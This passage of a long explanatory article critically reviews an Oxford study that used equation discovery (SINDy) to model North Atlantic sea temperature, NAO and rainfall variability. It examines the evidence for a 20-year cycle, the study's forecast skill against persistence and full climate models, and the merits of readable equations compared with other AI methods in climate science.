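Timing is also a problem, because the equations relate present rainfall to the present rate of change in sea temperature, whereas a change in deep sinking would probably take years to alter the heat that the AMOC carries north. Any further effect on the NAO is uncertain too. *The NAO decadal predictability determined by initial ocean heat content anomalies* (Athanasiadis, Nicolì and colleagues, 2026) examined the starting conditions of forecasts for past years and found no AMOC anomalies that could explain how the NAO later developed. The paper does not rule out an important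 role for the AMOC in the real ocean.

The most serious objection is that three studies that Nicoll and colleagues cite attribute the density changes in a cycle of about 20 years mostly to temperature rather than salinity (Álvarez García et al., 2008; Menary et al., 2015; Zhao et al., 2017). Nicoll and colleagues respond that rainfall may act only partly through fresh water and may also be a proxy for the heat released in the air. That is possible, but it makes fresh water an unlikely main driver of the 20-year cycle, and the heating mechanism has better support.

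### One index for two mechanisms

The rainfall index cannot separate the two mechanisms because the same rain both heats the air and freshens the sea. In his review of the preprint by Nicoll and colleagues, Stéphane Vannitsem wrote that rainfall "probably would not be my first choice of variables". He suggested three alternatives that would help tell the processes apart: the heat the sea loses through evaporation, the heat it loses by direct contact with the air, and the flow of fresh water into the sea.

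The team agreed that Vannitsem's three quantities would be more informative than rainfall, but used rainfall because of the risk of overfitting and because rainfall matters to people. The concern about overfitting is reasonable, since replacing rainfall with the three quantities would give five variables and raise the number of candidate terms from 30 to 105.

The researchers could avoid most of that problem by changing one variable at a time. A fit with A, N and either the flow of fresh water or the heat from evaporation would still have 30 terms. They could also replace the regional rainfall index with rain near the Azores, and then with rain over the Labrador Sea. If NP remained in the pressure equation only with Azores rain, the heating explanation would be more convincing. They report no such comparison.

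### What would show cause and effect

Nicoll and colleagues accept that their equations cannot distinguish cause from effect. Yet they conclude that the model's forecasts demonstrate a "crucial role" for processes such as latent heating in the predictability of the North Atlantic. Supporting that claim would at least require comparing forecasts made with and without rainfall.

One way to start would be to run the anonymous referee's experiments with deleted terms. These could also let one variable affect another but not the reverse. If the 20-year cycle disappeared when P was held at zero, the cycle in the model would depend on rainfall. This might not be true of the Atlantic itself, because the rainfall terms might represent something else that varies with rain.

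A full climate model offers a better test, because scientists can change one process and leave the other alone. They could warm the air near the Azores by as much as extra rain would, without adding water to the sea. In separate simulations, they could add fresh water to the Labrador Sea without warming the air. Each experiment would need many runs with the change and as many without it, because random weather could hide the effect in a single run. To test the AP term, they could impose the same cool ocean in every run and vary only the heat released by rain.

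Such experiments can exaggerate the response of rainfall. Kolstad gives the example of simulations that forced tropical Atlantic temperatures towards chosen values, which drove an unrealistic flow of heat from the sea into the air. The climate model may also have the wrong feedbacks. A preliminary analysis by Kolstad and O'Reilly suggests that in some forecasting models, sea temperatures weaken the NAO through processes that strengthen it in the real world. A convincing test would therefore need several models, and each should first reproduce the observed link between November sea temperatures and the winter NAO.

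Nicoll and colleagues say they are already comparing their equations with coupled climate model simulations to find out which physical processes the terms represent.

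## Is the 20-year cycle real?

The North Atlantic probably varies over periods of roughly 20 years, but the evidence for a regular cycle is weak. Records since 1900 cover only about six repetitions, random weather can produce similar peaks, and earlier studies give periods between 20 and 30 years. Nicoll and colleagues propose a plausible explanation for the cycle in the real ocean, but their equations seem to produce it in a different way.

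### Peaks in the model and in the records

A power spectrum shows how much of a record's variation occurs at each period, so a repeating cycle appears as a peak. Nicoll and colleagues compared the spectra of their 50,000-year simulation with those of monthly records for 1900–2022, which combine ERA-20C up to 1949 with ERA5 from 1950.

| Period | Observed records | 26-term model |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 years | Strong peak in the NAO | Absent |
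| About 13.5 years | NAO and rainfall | Small peaks in the NAO and rainfall |
| About 15.5 years | AMV | AMV |
| 20 years | Significant in the NAO and rainfall, borderline in the AMV | Strong peaks in all three |
| About 29 years | Rainfall | Rainfall |
| About 35 years | AMV and NAO | Strong peaks in the AMV and NAO |
| 50–70 years | Strong in the AMV | Poorly reproduced |

The model has no significant peaks at periods shorter than eight years, and the 12-month smoothing explains only part of this. The smoothing removes an annual cycle completely and shrinks a two-year cycle by about a third, but it shrinks a 7.7-year cycle by less than 3%. The NAO's 7.7-year cycle was therefore almost intact in the data given to SINDy, but the resulting equations do not reproduce it.

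The team describes the model as one of decadal variability because the match is poor at 50–70 years. The model provides little information about the slow swings that gave the AMV its name.

The match at 20 years is also less independent than it looks, because 73 of the 123 observed years are the training years.

### How a cycle emerges from monthly changes

Nicoll and colleagues call the 20-year cycle emergent because they fitted the equations to month-to-month changes and gave SINDy no period to match. They find this "quite remarkable".

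Differential equations fitted to a short record often produce cycles longer than the record. In the spring example, the readings covered only five seconds, but the fitted equation dv/dt = −0.97x − 0.18v gives a bounce of 6.4 seconds, close to the true 6.3. The period can be estimated from less than one full bounce because the spring's pull at each position determines how long a bounce takes.

The Oxford cycle is emergent in the same sense. It suggests one set of rules can account for both the monthly changes and the slow swings in the training data, but is not separate evidence that the swings will continue.

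### Could random weather produce the peak?

In the simple equation from He and colleagues' review, C dT/dt = −λT + F, the sea accumulates random heating and cooling. If F is equally strong at all periods (white noise), the power of the temperature variations is

|F|² / (λ² + C²ω²)

where ω is 2π divided by the period. For fast changes, C²ω² is much larger than λ², so halving the period cuts the power to a quarter. For very slow changes, λ² dominates and the spectrum levels off. Scientists call this pattern red noise. It has more power at long periods but no preferred period, so the formula has no peak.

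Any single record of red noise still has peaks by chance. To test an observed peak, you fit a red noise model to the record and calculate how high the spectrum of such noise would rise by chance at each period. If red noise would exceed the peak only 5% of the time, the peak is significant at the 5% level.

A spectrum tests many periods at once. By a rough calculation, a 123-year record can distinguish about 14 periods between 8 and 62 years. If each has a 5% chance of a false peak, the chance of at least one is about 50%. A peak at the same period in several indices is harder to explain by luck, but the North Atlantic Oscillation strongly affects rainfall, so the indices are not independent tests.

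The period itself is uncertain too. The nearest periods that the record can separate from 20.5 years are about 17.6 and 24.6 years.

Longer records give some support for a 20-year cycle. Vannitsem and Ghil (2017), in *Evidence of coupling in ocean-atmosphere dynamics over the North Atlantic*, cite a 1995 study by Plaut, Ghil and Vautard that found variations of 20–30 years in 335 years of central England temperatures. Nicoll and colleagues cite ice-core evidence for a period near 20 years. Both records cover many more cycles, but neither measures Atlantic temperatures directly.

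### Fast cooling, slow warming

A positive NAO may first cool the subpolar ocean and later warm it. In the observations that Nicoll and colleagues analysed, warm water builds up there and in the Labrador Sea about 6–8 years after a positive NAO, and the AMV peaks after 8–10 years. The team attributes this warming to slow changes in the AMOC and in the subpolar gyre, a system of currents that circles south of Greenland.

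Climate model studies of single winters support the idea of two responses. *Fast and slow subpolar ocean responses to the North Atlantic Oscillation* (Khatri, Williams and colleagues, 2022) used simulated forecasts of past years. The fast response to one winter's NAO lasted through winter and spring. The slow response lasted another three to four years, as the gyre and the overturning spread temperature anomalies of the opposite sign. *Contrasting Fast and Slow Ocean Thermal, Carbon and Nutrient Responses* (Khatri and Williams, 2025) also found fast and slow responses in an Earth system model.

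A made-up example shows how the NAO's effect on sea temperature can change sign. Suppose each positive NAO winter cools the sea by 0.2 °C that year, then warms it by 0.1 °C in each of the next three years. If the NAO stays positive for ten years, the sea is 0.2 °C colder than normal in the first year, 0.1 °C colder in the second, normal in the third, and 0.1 °C warmer from the fourth year on. When the NAO returns to neutral, the cooling stops before the warming does, so the sea is 0.3 °C warmer than normal for one year.

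This is how the immediate cooling represented by the term −1.75N can coexist with the long-term warming that O'Reilly, Zanna and Woollings found. The model in *An ocean memory perspective* (2024), by the same group as the 2022 paper, reproduces this shift from cooling over seasons to warming over decades.

The conflict matters most for the slowest swings. He and colleagues report that a running total of past NAO values closely follows the observed AMV. This requires a positive NAO to raise the sea temperature, but the −1.75N term lowers it. The wrong sign at long periods may be another reason the equations reproduce the 50–70-year swings poorly.

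The observed delay of 8–10 years is weaker evidence than it seems. To measure the lags, Nicoll and colleagues kept only variations with periods of 10 to 30 years, which makes even random data look like an oscillation. Suppose two random series are exact opposites at every moment. By a rough calculation, after ideal filtering they have a positive correlation of about 0.66 when one is shifted by seven years in either direction. So the immediate cooling alone could produce an apparent warming several years later. If the delayed warming is real, the correlation should be stronger when the NAO comes first than when the sea does. The single-winter simulations avoid this problem because they follow the ocean after a known event.

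### The equations seem to use a different loop

The equations include neither the AMOC nor past values, so they cannot directly represent the delayed warming. Two of their largest linear terms suggest another source for the cycle. A warm sea raises the NAO index (1.45A), and a positive NAO cools the sea (−1.75N). The cool sea then lowers the NAO index, and a negative NAO warms the sea again.

This is the weight on a spring once more, with A and N in place of distance and velocity. On their own, the two terms give a period of

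2π / √(1.75 × 1.45) ≈ 3.9 decades

or 39 years. If rainfall stays half a standard deviation above normal, the cross terms raise the coefficients to 2.79 and 2.49, and the period falls to 24 years. The full model has many other terms and its rainfall keeps changing, so this does not prove where its 20-year cycle comes from. It does show that the equations can produce swings of about the right length without slow currents.

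In this loop, the sea warms again because the NAO has turned negative, whereas the team's explanation is that the earlier positive NAO strengthened the currents. The loop also depends on a warm sea raising the NAO index, but Nicoll and colleagues expect a cool subpolar ocean to favour a positive NAO.

The lags fit the loop fairly well. In a spring-like cycle of 20 years, the sea would be coldest five years after the NAO peaks, or somewhat sooner if the sea also tends to return to normal by itself. The delay is about three years in the model, but in the observations the sea is coldest at about the same time as the NAO peaks.

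Rainfall shows a similar mismatch. In the model, it is lowest about three years after the NAO peaks, but in the observations it is lowest at about the same time as the peak.

### Similar periods in earlier studies

*Forecast Skill and Predictability of Observed Atlantic Sea Surface Temperatures* (Zanna, 2012) fitted a linear inverse model (linear equations with random forcing) to yearly data for 1870–2009. One of the model's patterns oscillates with a period of 21.1 years. Two others have periods of 13.4 and 36.8 years, close to other peaks in the Oxford model.

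But the 21.1-year pattern shrinks to 37% of its size in 4.9 years and to about 1% after one full cycle, whereas the weight on the spring keeps about half of its swing after each bounce. With random forcing, such a short-lived pattern would spread its power over periods from roughly 12 to 67 years, so you would hardly see a peak. Zanna concluded that Atlantic temperatures were predictable because the patterns decayed slowly, not because they oscillated, and warned that 140 years of data might be too few.

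*Simultaneous Evolution of Gyre and Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation Anomalies* (Zhao, Reichler and colleagues, 2017) found a more persistent oscillation, with a period of 19.7 years and a decay time of 14.6 years, so about a quarter of it remains after one cycle. The data came from a 4,000-year climate model simulation rather than observations of the Atlantic. The oscillation was nearly identical in each 1,000-year quarter, so it is unlikely to be a chance result within that model.

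In the simulation, currents bring extra heat to the eastern side of the subpolar gyre, and the warm water takes about ten years to travel round to the centre. There it changes the currents, which then cool the eastern side and start the other half of the cycle. When Zhao and colleagues removed the influence of ocean heat on the other variables, the oscillation disappeared. They concluded that the cycle is probably an oscillation of the ocean alone and that the NAO supplies part of its energy. The Oxford team's hypothesis is very similar.

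Vannitsem and Ghil instead argued that the ocean and atmosphere produce the variation together. They studied sea temperature, sea level and the pressure pattern about five kilometres up, using reanalyses for 1958–2010, and found a shared variation with a period of 25–30 years. That record covers only about two cycles, and the variation did not reach 95% significance in standard tests. When they shifted each series by a random number of years, the shared signal could no longer be distinguished from the background, which suggests that the three series were varying together.

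These studies make a two- to three-decade variation more credible, but they differ on its precise period and on whether the atmosphere helps create the cycle or only keeps it going.

### Currents, weather or pollution?

The AMV might arise without ocean currents. In 2015, Clement and colleagues showed that climate models with a motionless ocean can produce an AMV about as persistent as the one in models with currents, although its swings are too large. On this view, the AMV could be red noise that comes mainly from the weather, including the NAO. The 20-year peak would then be due to chance, since red noise has no preferred period.

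Critics replied that the flow of heat between sea and air supports a different explanation. Heat should flow into the water if the atmosphere is warming the sea, and from the water into the air if currents are warming it. He and colleagues report that observations show the first pattern from year to year and the second over several decades, and that models with a motionless ocean do not show this reversal.

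In 2017, Cane and colleagues objected that even a weak influence from the ocean could produce the reversal, so the reversal cannot be used to identify the main cause. The same year, Delworth and colleagues argued that ocean currents are central to linking the NAO to the AMV outside the tropics. A 2019 review by Zhang and colleagues found strong evidence that the AMOC is a key driver of the AMV.

The 2026 review by He and colleagues concludes that models with a motionless ocean probably omit important processes, but that it is still unclear whether these processes strengthen or weaken the AMV.

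Pollution and volcanic eruptions could also drive the AMV, because particles in the air reflect sunlight and cool the sea. When climate models include such outside influences, the average of many simulations closely matches the timing of the AMV observed in recent decades. But the simulated swings are much too small, and the observed pattern of warming and cooling looks more like natural variability. According to He and colleagues, the matter is not settled.

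This is a problem for the Oxford equations, which include no outside influences. An earlier study by He and colleagues (2023) proposed that these influences became dominant after 1950, the year the Oxford training data begin. If pollution cooled the Atlantic for many years, SINDy could only attribute the cooling to sea temperature, pressure and rainfall.

Pollution is a better explanation for the longer swings than for a 20-year cycle, since emissions did not rise and fall every 20 years. Volcanoes are a stronger candidate for the 20-year cycle. Nicoll's team cites a 2015 study by Swingedouw and colleagues that linked 20-year variations in the ocean circulation to the timing of eruptions. Three large eruptions occurred during the training period: Agung in 1963, El Chichón in 1982 and Pinatubo in 1991. Nicoll's team also mentions the Moon's 18.6-year orbital cycle, which a 123-year record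 is too short to distinguish from a 20-year cycle.

### A fading oscillation or chaos?

Nicoll and colleagues describe the real 20-year cycle as a damped oscillation that the atmosphere keeps going. Their model, however, has no random weather and sustains its oscillation through chaos. The anonymous referee of the preprint noticed this and wrote that the "stochastic driving" (random forcing) is "internally generated within the model". The published paper adopts nearly the same explanation.

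If the weather stopped disturbing the Atlantic, a damped oscillation would fade, while a chaotic one would continue. Both can produce broad spectral peaks, so the spectra cannot show which description is right.

The team rejected every model that came to rest, so a damped oscillation could not have been chosen. The chosen model's self-sustaining behavior is therefore not evidence that the real ocean is chaotic.

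Chaos is still possible. Vannitsem and Ghil's work builds on a simplified model of the ocean and atmosphere in which a slow, repeating loop becomes unstable and then chaotic, but its period still dominates the motion. This resembles the step from the 16-term Oxford model, which repeats a loop, to the 26-term model. But the period in the simplified model ranges from about 10 to 70 years, depending on the depth of the ocean's well-mixed surface layer.

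Comparing the equations with a linear inverse model, which uses linear equations with random forcing, would help to settle this. If the linear model matched the spectra and predicted the indices equally well, chaos would not be needed to explain the Atlantic's 20-year variations. Vannitsem noted that the variation the equations don't explain could also show how much noise to add.

How far ahead anyone could predict the cycle depends partly on whether it is a damped oscillation or chaotic. In a damped oscillation, new weather gradually erases the influence of the starting conditions, however well you measure them. In a chaotic system without noise, more accurate starting measurements would extend the forecast.

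## How well do the equations predict?

The equations predict sea temperature well a year ahead, but so does assuming that it will stay the same. Their NAO forecasts show some skill for about three years. The rainfall scores are harder to interpret because they are very poor in the training years and good in the test years.

### The forecast test

Nicoll and colleagues started the 26-term model from observed values of A, N and P, ran it forward for ten years in monthly steps, and compared the results with the reanalysis data. They started a new forecast every six months, which gave 126 forecasts in the training data, with starts from 1950 to 2012, and 60 in the test data.

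According to the paper, the test forecasts started between January 1900 and December 1939, but starting one every six months over that period would give 80 forecasts. Sixty forecasts would cover only the starts from 1900 to 1929. The team probably used this shorter period, since the last ten-year forecast would then end in 1939, just before the validation years.

The Oxford researchers scored the forecasts using the method from *Decadal predictability of North Atlantic blocking and the NAO* (Athanasiadis, Yeager and colleagues, 2020). They averaged the predicted index over a range of forecast years, such as years 2 to 4, and averaged the observed index over the same years. They then calculated the correlation between the two averages across all the starting dates. A ten-year forecast has 55 possible ranges. Longer ranges average out more of the random weather, which can make a slow signal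 easier to see.

Longer ranges also leave fewer independent cases. Two ten-year averages that start six months apart share nine and a half years, and the 40 test years contain only four non-overlapping ten-year averages. The team allowed for this by resampling the forecasts in blocks before testing whether each correlation was above zero, but the paper does not give the block length.

### Scores for the first year

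| Score for year 1 | Sea temperature | NAO | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, training data | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Correlation, test data | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Explained variance, training data | 0.65 | 0.10 | −6.62 |
| Explained variance, test data | 0.81 | −0.48 | 0.40 |

The preprint by Nicoll and colleagues presented the forecast results only as a colour chart. The team added these numbers after both referees asked for them. The anonymous referee wanted "a few concrete numbers", and the other, Vannitsem, wanted to know how much of the observed variation the model represents.

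Correlation measures whether the forecasts and the observations rise and fall together, whatever the size of their swings. Explained variance also takes the size into account. The usual formula is

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the observations)

A perfect forecast scores 1. Always forecasting the long-term average scores 0, and forecasts worse than that score below 0.

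Suppose the rainfall index is −1, 0 and 1 in three successive years, and the forecasts are −3, 0 and 3. The correlation is 1 because each forecast is three times the observed value. But the errors are −2, 0 and 2, so the squared errors add up to 8, whereas forecasting zero every year would give a total of 2. The explained variance is therefore 1 − 8/2 = −3.

The score of −6.62 for rainfall in the training years means that the average squared error was about 7.6 times the variance of the observations, so a typical error was almost three times as large as a typical departure from average rainfall. Together with the correlation of 0.11, this error implies that the forecasts varied about 2.7 times as much as the observations, unless they were consistently too wet or too dry.

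The NAO forecasts for the test years have a similar but smaller problem. By the same calculation, they varied about 1.4 times as much as the observations. With a correlation of only 0.52, they should have varied about half as much as the observations, because forecasts based on limited information should stay closer to normal. Shrinking them by the right factor would have raised the explained variance from −0.48 to about 0.27 (the square of 0.52) without changing the correlation. For rainfall in the training years, the same correction would raise the explained variance only to about 0.01.

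### Did the starting values contain part of the answer?

The first-year correlations for the NAO are surprisingly high for an index that can change sign within weeks. If monthly NAO values were unrelated, the correlation between one month's value and the 12-month average starting that month would be only about 0.29.

The smoothing might explain the difference. Nicoll and colleagues fitted the equations to 12-month running averages. If they also started each forecast from a 12-month average centred on its starting date, about half the months in that average would fall in the year they were trying to predict. That overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5, close to the reported 0.54 and 0.52.

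The paper does not make this clear. It describes the starting values as "observed monthly mean data", which suggests single months, and the NAO persists a little from one month to the next. It is also slightly unclear which months make up year 1. In the paper's example, years 2 to 8 of a forecast from January 1950 are 1952–1958, so year 1 would be 1951 and there would be no overlap. But year 10 would then be 1960, after the ten-year run has ended, so the example is probably off by a year. The published code is worth checking before relying on the NAO scores.

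The equations describe how 12-month averages change. If the forecasts did start from single months, one unusually wet or stormy month could put a forecast far from the state that the equations are meant to represent.

### Why does rainfall score better on unseen data?

The first-year correlation for rainfall rises from 0.11 in the training years to 0.70 in the test years. Models usually do worse on data they have not seen, so rainfall was probably easier to predict in the earlier record.

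Part of the reason may be that the ERA5 reanalysis used many more kinds of measurement than the ERA-20C reanalysis. These kinds changed over the decades, which could add variations to ERA5's rainfall that three equations cannot predict.

The test years also include a large, slow change from a mostly cool North Atlantic early in the century to a warm one in the 1920s. If recorded rainfall rose with the sea temperature, or drifted as more ships reported the weather, then each year's rainfall would be a good predictor of the next year's. The comparison with persistence supports this explanation, because in the test years the starting value predicted the next year's rainfall about as well as the equations did. The correlation of 0.70 may therefore mostly reflect slow change in the rainfall record.

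Nicoll and colleagues describe the model as "particularly good" at predicting rainfall in both periods, and report that the rainfall forecasts improve relative to those of the other two indices when the range begins later. That description is hard to reconcile with the first-year scores for the training data. Tracked changes in the manuscript show that they wrote it before adding the numbers and then left it unchanged.

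Rainfall forecasts could still improve after a bad first year. If an unusual starting value for P throws the forecast off, its effect may fade while sea temperature, which changes more slowly, continues to affect rainfall. This would fit the team's explanation that the rainfall forecasts work because rain follows the slow warming and cooling of the ocean. If so, a forecast of A combined with a simple rule for how much rain a warm ocean brings might do as well as the full equations.

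### Do the equations beat persistence?

The correlations for sea temperature fall slowly as lead time increases but remain significant up to ten years ahead. For three-year averages of the NAO, the correlations are significant up to three years ahead in both the training and test data.

A significant correlation here means only that the correlation is probably above zero, which is a low standard for something that changes as slowly as the AMV. If sea temperature followed a perfect 60-year cycle, using today's value as the forecast, without any equations, would give a correlation of 0.87 five years ahead and 0.5 ten years ahead.

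An anonymous referee suggested persistence as a benchmark, which means using the starting values themselves as the forecast. Nicoll and colleagues calculated how well this forecast matched the observations in year 1, and found no significant difference between it and the model for any of the three indices in either dataset. They accept that the equations add little information beyond the starting values at short lead times.

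They also reply that the model's main variations take about 20 years or longer, so forecasts of up to ten years are too short to test them. In their view, matching persistence in this range does not rule out better results at longer lead times and for longer averages.

It is true that year 1 is a poor place to look for an advantage. But ten years is long enough to show whether the model captures a 20-year cycle:

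| Time ahead | Correlation of a perfect 20-year cycle with its starting value |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.95 |
| 3 years | 0.59 |
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | −1 |

A persistence forecast assumes that conditions stay as they were at the start. It is nearly right after one year, useless after five and in the opposite phase of the cycle after ten. A model that captured the cycle should therefore beat persistence most clearly in the second half of its forecasts, but the paper reports the comparison only for year 1. The team already had the later forecasts, and calculating persistence requires only the starting values and the observations.

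The team mentions that predictions at longer lead times improved greatly and beat persistence when it ran an ensemble, a group of forecasts from the same date. This is plausible because averaging many runs of a chaotic model cancels much of the unpredictable variation. Averaging would also shrink the excessive swings that lowered the explained variance.

The ensemble results are "not shown here", and the paper gives no scores. It says the ensemble must be "correctly" initialised but doesn't explain how. If the team adjusted the starting values to improve the scores for 1900–1939, those years would not be a fair test. Until the team publishes the method and the results, the only evidence that the equations beat persistence is one sentence in the paper.

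### The missing linear benchmark

Both referees also suggested a comparison with a linear inverse model (LIM). A LIM is a harder standard than persistence because it can represent anomalies that fade and indices that influence one another.

With one variable, a LIM forecasts that the current anomaly will fade over time. If half of an anomaly typically remains after a year, a starting value of 2 gives a forecast of 1 after one year and 0.5 after two. With three variables, the forecast for sea temperature can also depend on today's NAO. This model would need nine coefficients plus an estimate of the random forcing, while the Oxford model has 26 coefficients.

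Of the model's 26 terms, 17 are squares or products, and Nicoll and colleagues draw their main conclusions about rainfall from two kinds of product, AP and NP. If a linear inverse model (LIM) fitted to the same years predicted the indices equally well, the squares and products would not be needed for forecasting. They could still describe real physics, but the forecasts would not be evidence that they do. Vannitsem thought comparing the model with a LIM was probably beyond the scope of the paper, and the team left it for later.

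### How independent was the test?

The test years were not used to fit the coefficients and only slightly influenced the choice of model, through the observed power spectra. The ten-year gap between the end of the test data and the start of the training data also makes the test more independent, because sea temperatures are similar from one year to the next.

It is unclear whether the test data include the 1940s. The caption to the chart of forecast scores gives the test period as 1900 to 1949. If that is right, some of the scores come from the years that the team used to select the 26-term model.

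The paper gives forecast scores for only one of the 344 models. Scores for the others would show whether the result depends on the choice of model. The ten-term model would be especially interesting to test. It eventually comes to rest, so it fails as a simulation of the next 50,000 years, but it might still forecast the next five. If it did as well as the 26-term model, the extra terms would add nothing to the forecasts.

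This test used equations fitted to later years to predict earlier ones, whereas a real forecaster has only past data. The team could make the test more realistic by fitting the equations to an early period, such as 1950–1985, and forecasting the years that followed. That would leave very little data for the fit, but it would allow a comparison with full climate models, whose test forecasts mostly start in 1960 or later.

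### Comparison with full climate models

Doug Smith, one of the Oxford paper's four authors, led the best-known study of how well climate models predict the NAO over decades. *North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply* (Smith, Scaife and colleagues, 2020) used forecasts from 14 modelling systems, with 169 simulations for each starting year from 1960 to 2005. It averaged the winter NAO over years 2 to 9 of each forecast, which excludes the easier first year.

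The average of the 169 simulations had a correlation of 0.48 with the observed NAO, compared with 0.1 for persistence. When Smith and colleagues combined each year's forecast with those from the previous three years, making 676 simulations, the correlation rose to 0.79.

So many simulations were necessary because the predictable part of the NAO is about ten times too weak in the models. Each simulation contains a faint signal and a lot of random weather, and only averaging a very large number of them reveals the signal. The average rises and falls at roughly the right times but by far too little, so it correlates well but scores poorly on the size of its errors. The Oxford forecasts of the NAO, by contrast, vary too much.

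Smith and colleagues used the signal to improve their other forecasts. They scaled up the predicted NAO to a realistic size, then kept the 20 simulations that came closest to it. For winter rainfall in northern Europe, the average of all the simulations had no significant skill, but the selected simulations reached a correlation of 0.72. The selection also improved the AMV forecasts, but choosing the simulations with the best AMV made the NAO forecasts worse. Smith and colleagues conclude that the AMV is not the only driver of the NAO and suggest looking at other influences, such as the tropics, for which the Oxford equations have no variable.

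On this evidence, full climate models predict the NAO much better than the equations over most of a decade. They still had skill in years 6 to 9, with a correlation of 0.45, whereas the Oxford team reports significant NAO skill only up to about three years. Both studies define the NAO with the same areas around the Azores and Iceland, but the comparison is rough. Smith and colleagues predicted only winters, when the NAO is strongest, and used a huge ensemble, while the Oxford team's published scores come from single runs. Smith and colleagues' result also rests on few independent cases, because successive eight-year averages share seven years.

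In its 2026 forecast update, the WMO rates its skill at predicting five-year averages of the AMV as medium, meaning a correlation between 0.4 and 0.6. The Oxford model's correlation of 0.93 is for a single year, which is much easier to predict, and for a different version of the index. The higher figure therefore does not show that the model's three equations outperform the WMO's 250 simulations.

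The WMO also checks forecasts that it issued before the events. For 2021–2025, its predicted map of temperature anomalies had a correlation of 0.79 with the observed map. The correlation was 0.58 for air pressure and 0.38 for rainfall, and the forecast missed a spell of low pressure over the North Atlantic. The Oxford equations do not yet have a record of forecasts checked in this way.

The WMO's long-term skill scores for rainfall cover only land, while the Oxford scores for 1900–1939 measure how well the forecasts match modelled rain over the North Atlantic.

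### Rainfall may be easier to predict when the ocean is warm

Some starting conditions may allow better forecasts than others. In an abstract for a May 2026 conference in Vienna, Nicoll and colleagues reported that North Atlantic rainfall is more predictable when the AMV is positive.

The researchers calculated finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast two nearly identical forecasts separate over a chosen period. If the difference between them grows from 0.1 to 0.2 in five years, the exponent is ln(2)/5, or about 0.14 per year. A negative exponent means the forecasts converge, so a small error in the starting values matters less over time.

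You can see part of the reason in the rainfall equation. If two forecasts differ only slightly in P, the difference grows at a rate of

0.24P − 1.44A − 1.38N

per decade. With N and P at zero, the rate is −1.44 for a warm ocean (A = 1) and +1.44 for a cool one (A = −1). If those conditions lasted for five years, an error of 0.10 in rainfall would shrink to about 0.05 in the warm case and grow to about 0.21 in the cool case.

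This calculation, which is not in the abstract, leaves out errors in the other two indices. With N and P at zero, an error in the sea temperature index, A, initially grows at 1.16 per decade when A = 1 and shrinks at 1.52 per decade when A = −1. A warm ocean could therefore make rainfall more predictable but sea temperature less predictable. The full exponents combine all these effects as the three indices change.

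The team then examined several sets of forecasts from full climate models and found a similar pattern for rainfall. This is promising because those models calculate rain in a completely different way from the three equations. Even if the equations don't predict better than the larger models, forecasters could use them to judge when to trust a rainfall forecast. However, the abstract doesn't include figures or name the forecasting systems, so readers can't yet judge how large the difference is.

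## What does equation discovery offer climate science that other AI methods do not?

Equation discovery produces formulas that you can check by hand, analyse mathematically and write straight into a climate model. So far it has worked best for small-scale processes such as ocean eddies and clouds, where detailed simulations provide plenty of data for testing. There is much less evidence that it works for whole climate patterns like those in the North Atlantic.

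### The case for readable equations

Huntingford and colleagues argue that most AI methods are statistical and may fail in conditions unlike their training data. Climate scientists have to make predictions for such conditions, because greenhouse gases may rise far above today's levels. The researchers write that equations give scientists a better basis for deciding when to trust a model, though they don't guarantee better predictions in a new climate.

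One advantage of an equation is that you can compare it with known physics. This is a strong check for currents or clouds, because the equation must have the right units and conserve water and energy. The Oxford indices have no units and no conservation law applies to them, so you can check little more than whether the effects make sense. Some effects don't make sense. For example, when the other two indices are zero, a cool ocean increases rainfall as fast as a warm one.

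Equations also allow mathematical analysis. Huntingford and colleagues give the example of a 2003 model of El Niño, the warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years. Increasing one parameter, the strength with which currents carry heat along the equator, changes the model from a steady state to regular swings and then to chaos. Similar analysis might show how close part of the climate is to a tipping point, where a little more warming causes a major change. The Oxford equations cannot show this because they have no term for greenhouse gases or any other outside influence. Huntingford and colleagues note that SINDy can include such a term.

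Other kinds of analysis are possible, including one that is not in the Oxford paper. Start many copies of the 26-term model from slightly different values of A, N and P, so that they form a small cloud of points. The equations imply that the volume of this cloud grows at a rate of

0.39 − 1.01A − 0.87N + 0.26P

per decade. If the model stays within bounds, the cloud cannot expand for ever, so in the long run this rate cannot be positive on average. But it is +0.39 when all three indices are zero, which is their average in the training data. The model's long-run averages must therefore differ from the observed ones. If A and N shift equally and P stays at zero, each has to average at least 0.2, which means a warmer sea and a more positive NAO than in the real record. You could not work this out by reading the weights of a neural network.

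The claim that equations deserve more trust outside their training data is the hardest to support. In the Oxford equation for sea temperature, the term 0.67A² contributes +0.67 per decade when A is 1 and +6.0 when A is 3, while −0.18A contributes only −0.5 when A is 3. The squared terms become very large in conditions that the training data rarely or never include. A readable equation helps here mainly because readers can see when its predictions may be unreliable.

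### Three ways to model climate with AI

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | How scientists test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural emulators | Decades of reanalysis maps, or output from a climate model | A network that predicts the next map from the present one | Against later weather, or against the original climate model |
| Learned formulas or networks for small-scale processes | Detailed simulations, averaged onto a coarser grid | The effect of processes too small for a climate model's grid | Against other simulated data, then inside a climate model |
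| Low-order models | Records of a few indices | A few linked equations | Against other years and the long-run behaviour of the indices |

Emulators have been very successful for weather. They learn to predict the next few hours, then use each prediction to make the next, up to two weeks ahead, as Doug McNeall of the Met Office explains in Tandon's interviews, *Experts* (2026). They need far less computing power than traditional models, and ECMWF now issues an AI forecast alongside its conventional one. The climate modeller Tapio Schneider argues in *Headlines and inside stories* (2026) that we can trust such a forecast without understanding it, because we can check it every day.

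Nobody can yet check a climate projection against observations of the future it describes. William Collins of the University of East Anglia told Tandon that the central challenge is finding training data for that future. McNeall thinks a promising approach is to use AI to imitate or speed up existing climate models, which keeps the physics behind their projections.

In *AI and climate modeling update* (2026), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt describes early results from AIMIP, a project that compares emulators of the atmosphere trained on ERA5. The emulators make good short-term forecasts, but when researchers raise ocean temperatures everywhere, the emulators' responses differ widely and are mostly unreliable. Schmidt attributes this to how emulators work: they learn correlations and make predictions as if these will persist. For example, tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's,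 so an emulator may keep the air cool above an ocean that has suddenly warmed. None of these emulators can yet calculate how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide increases.

SINDy is a form of regression, so it also learns correlations. Writing the result as an equation lets other scientists see which correlations the model relies on, but it does not turn those correlations into laws of physics.

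### A formula for ocean eddies

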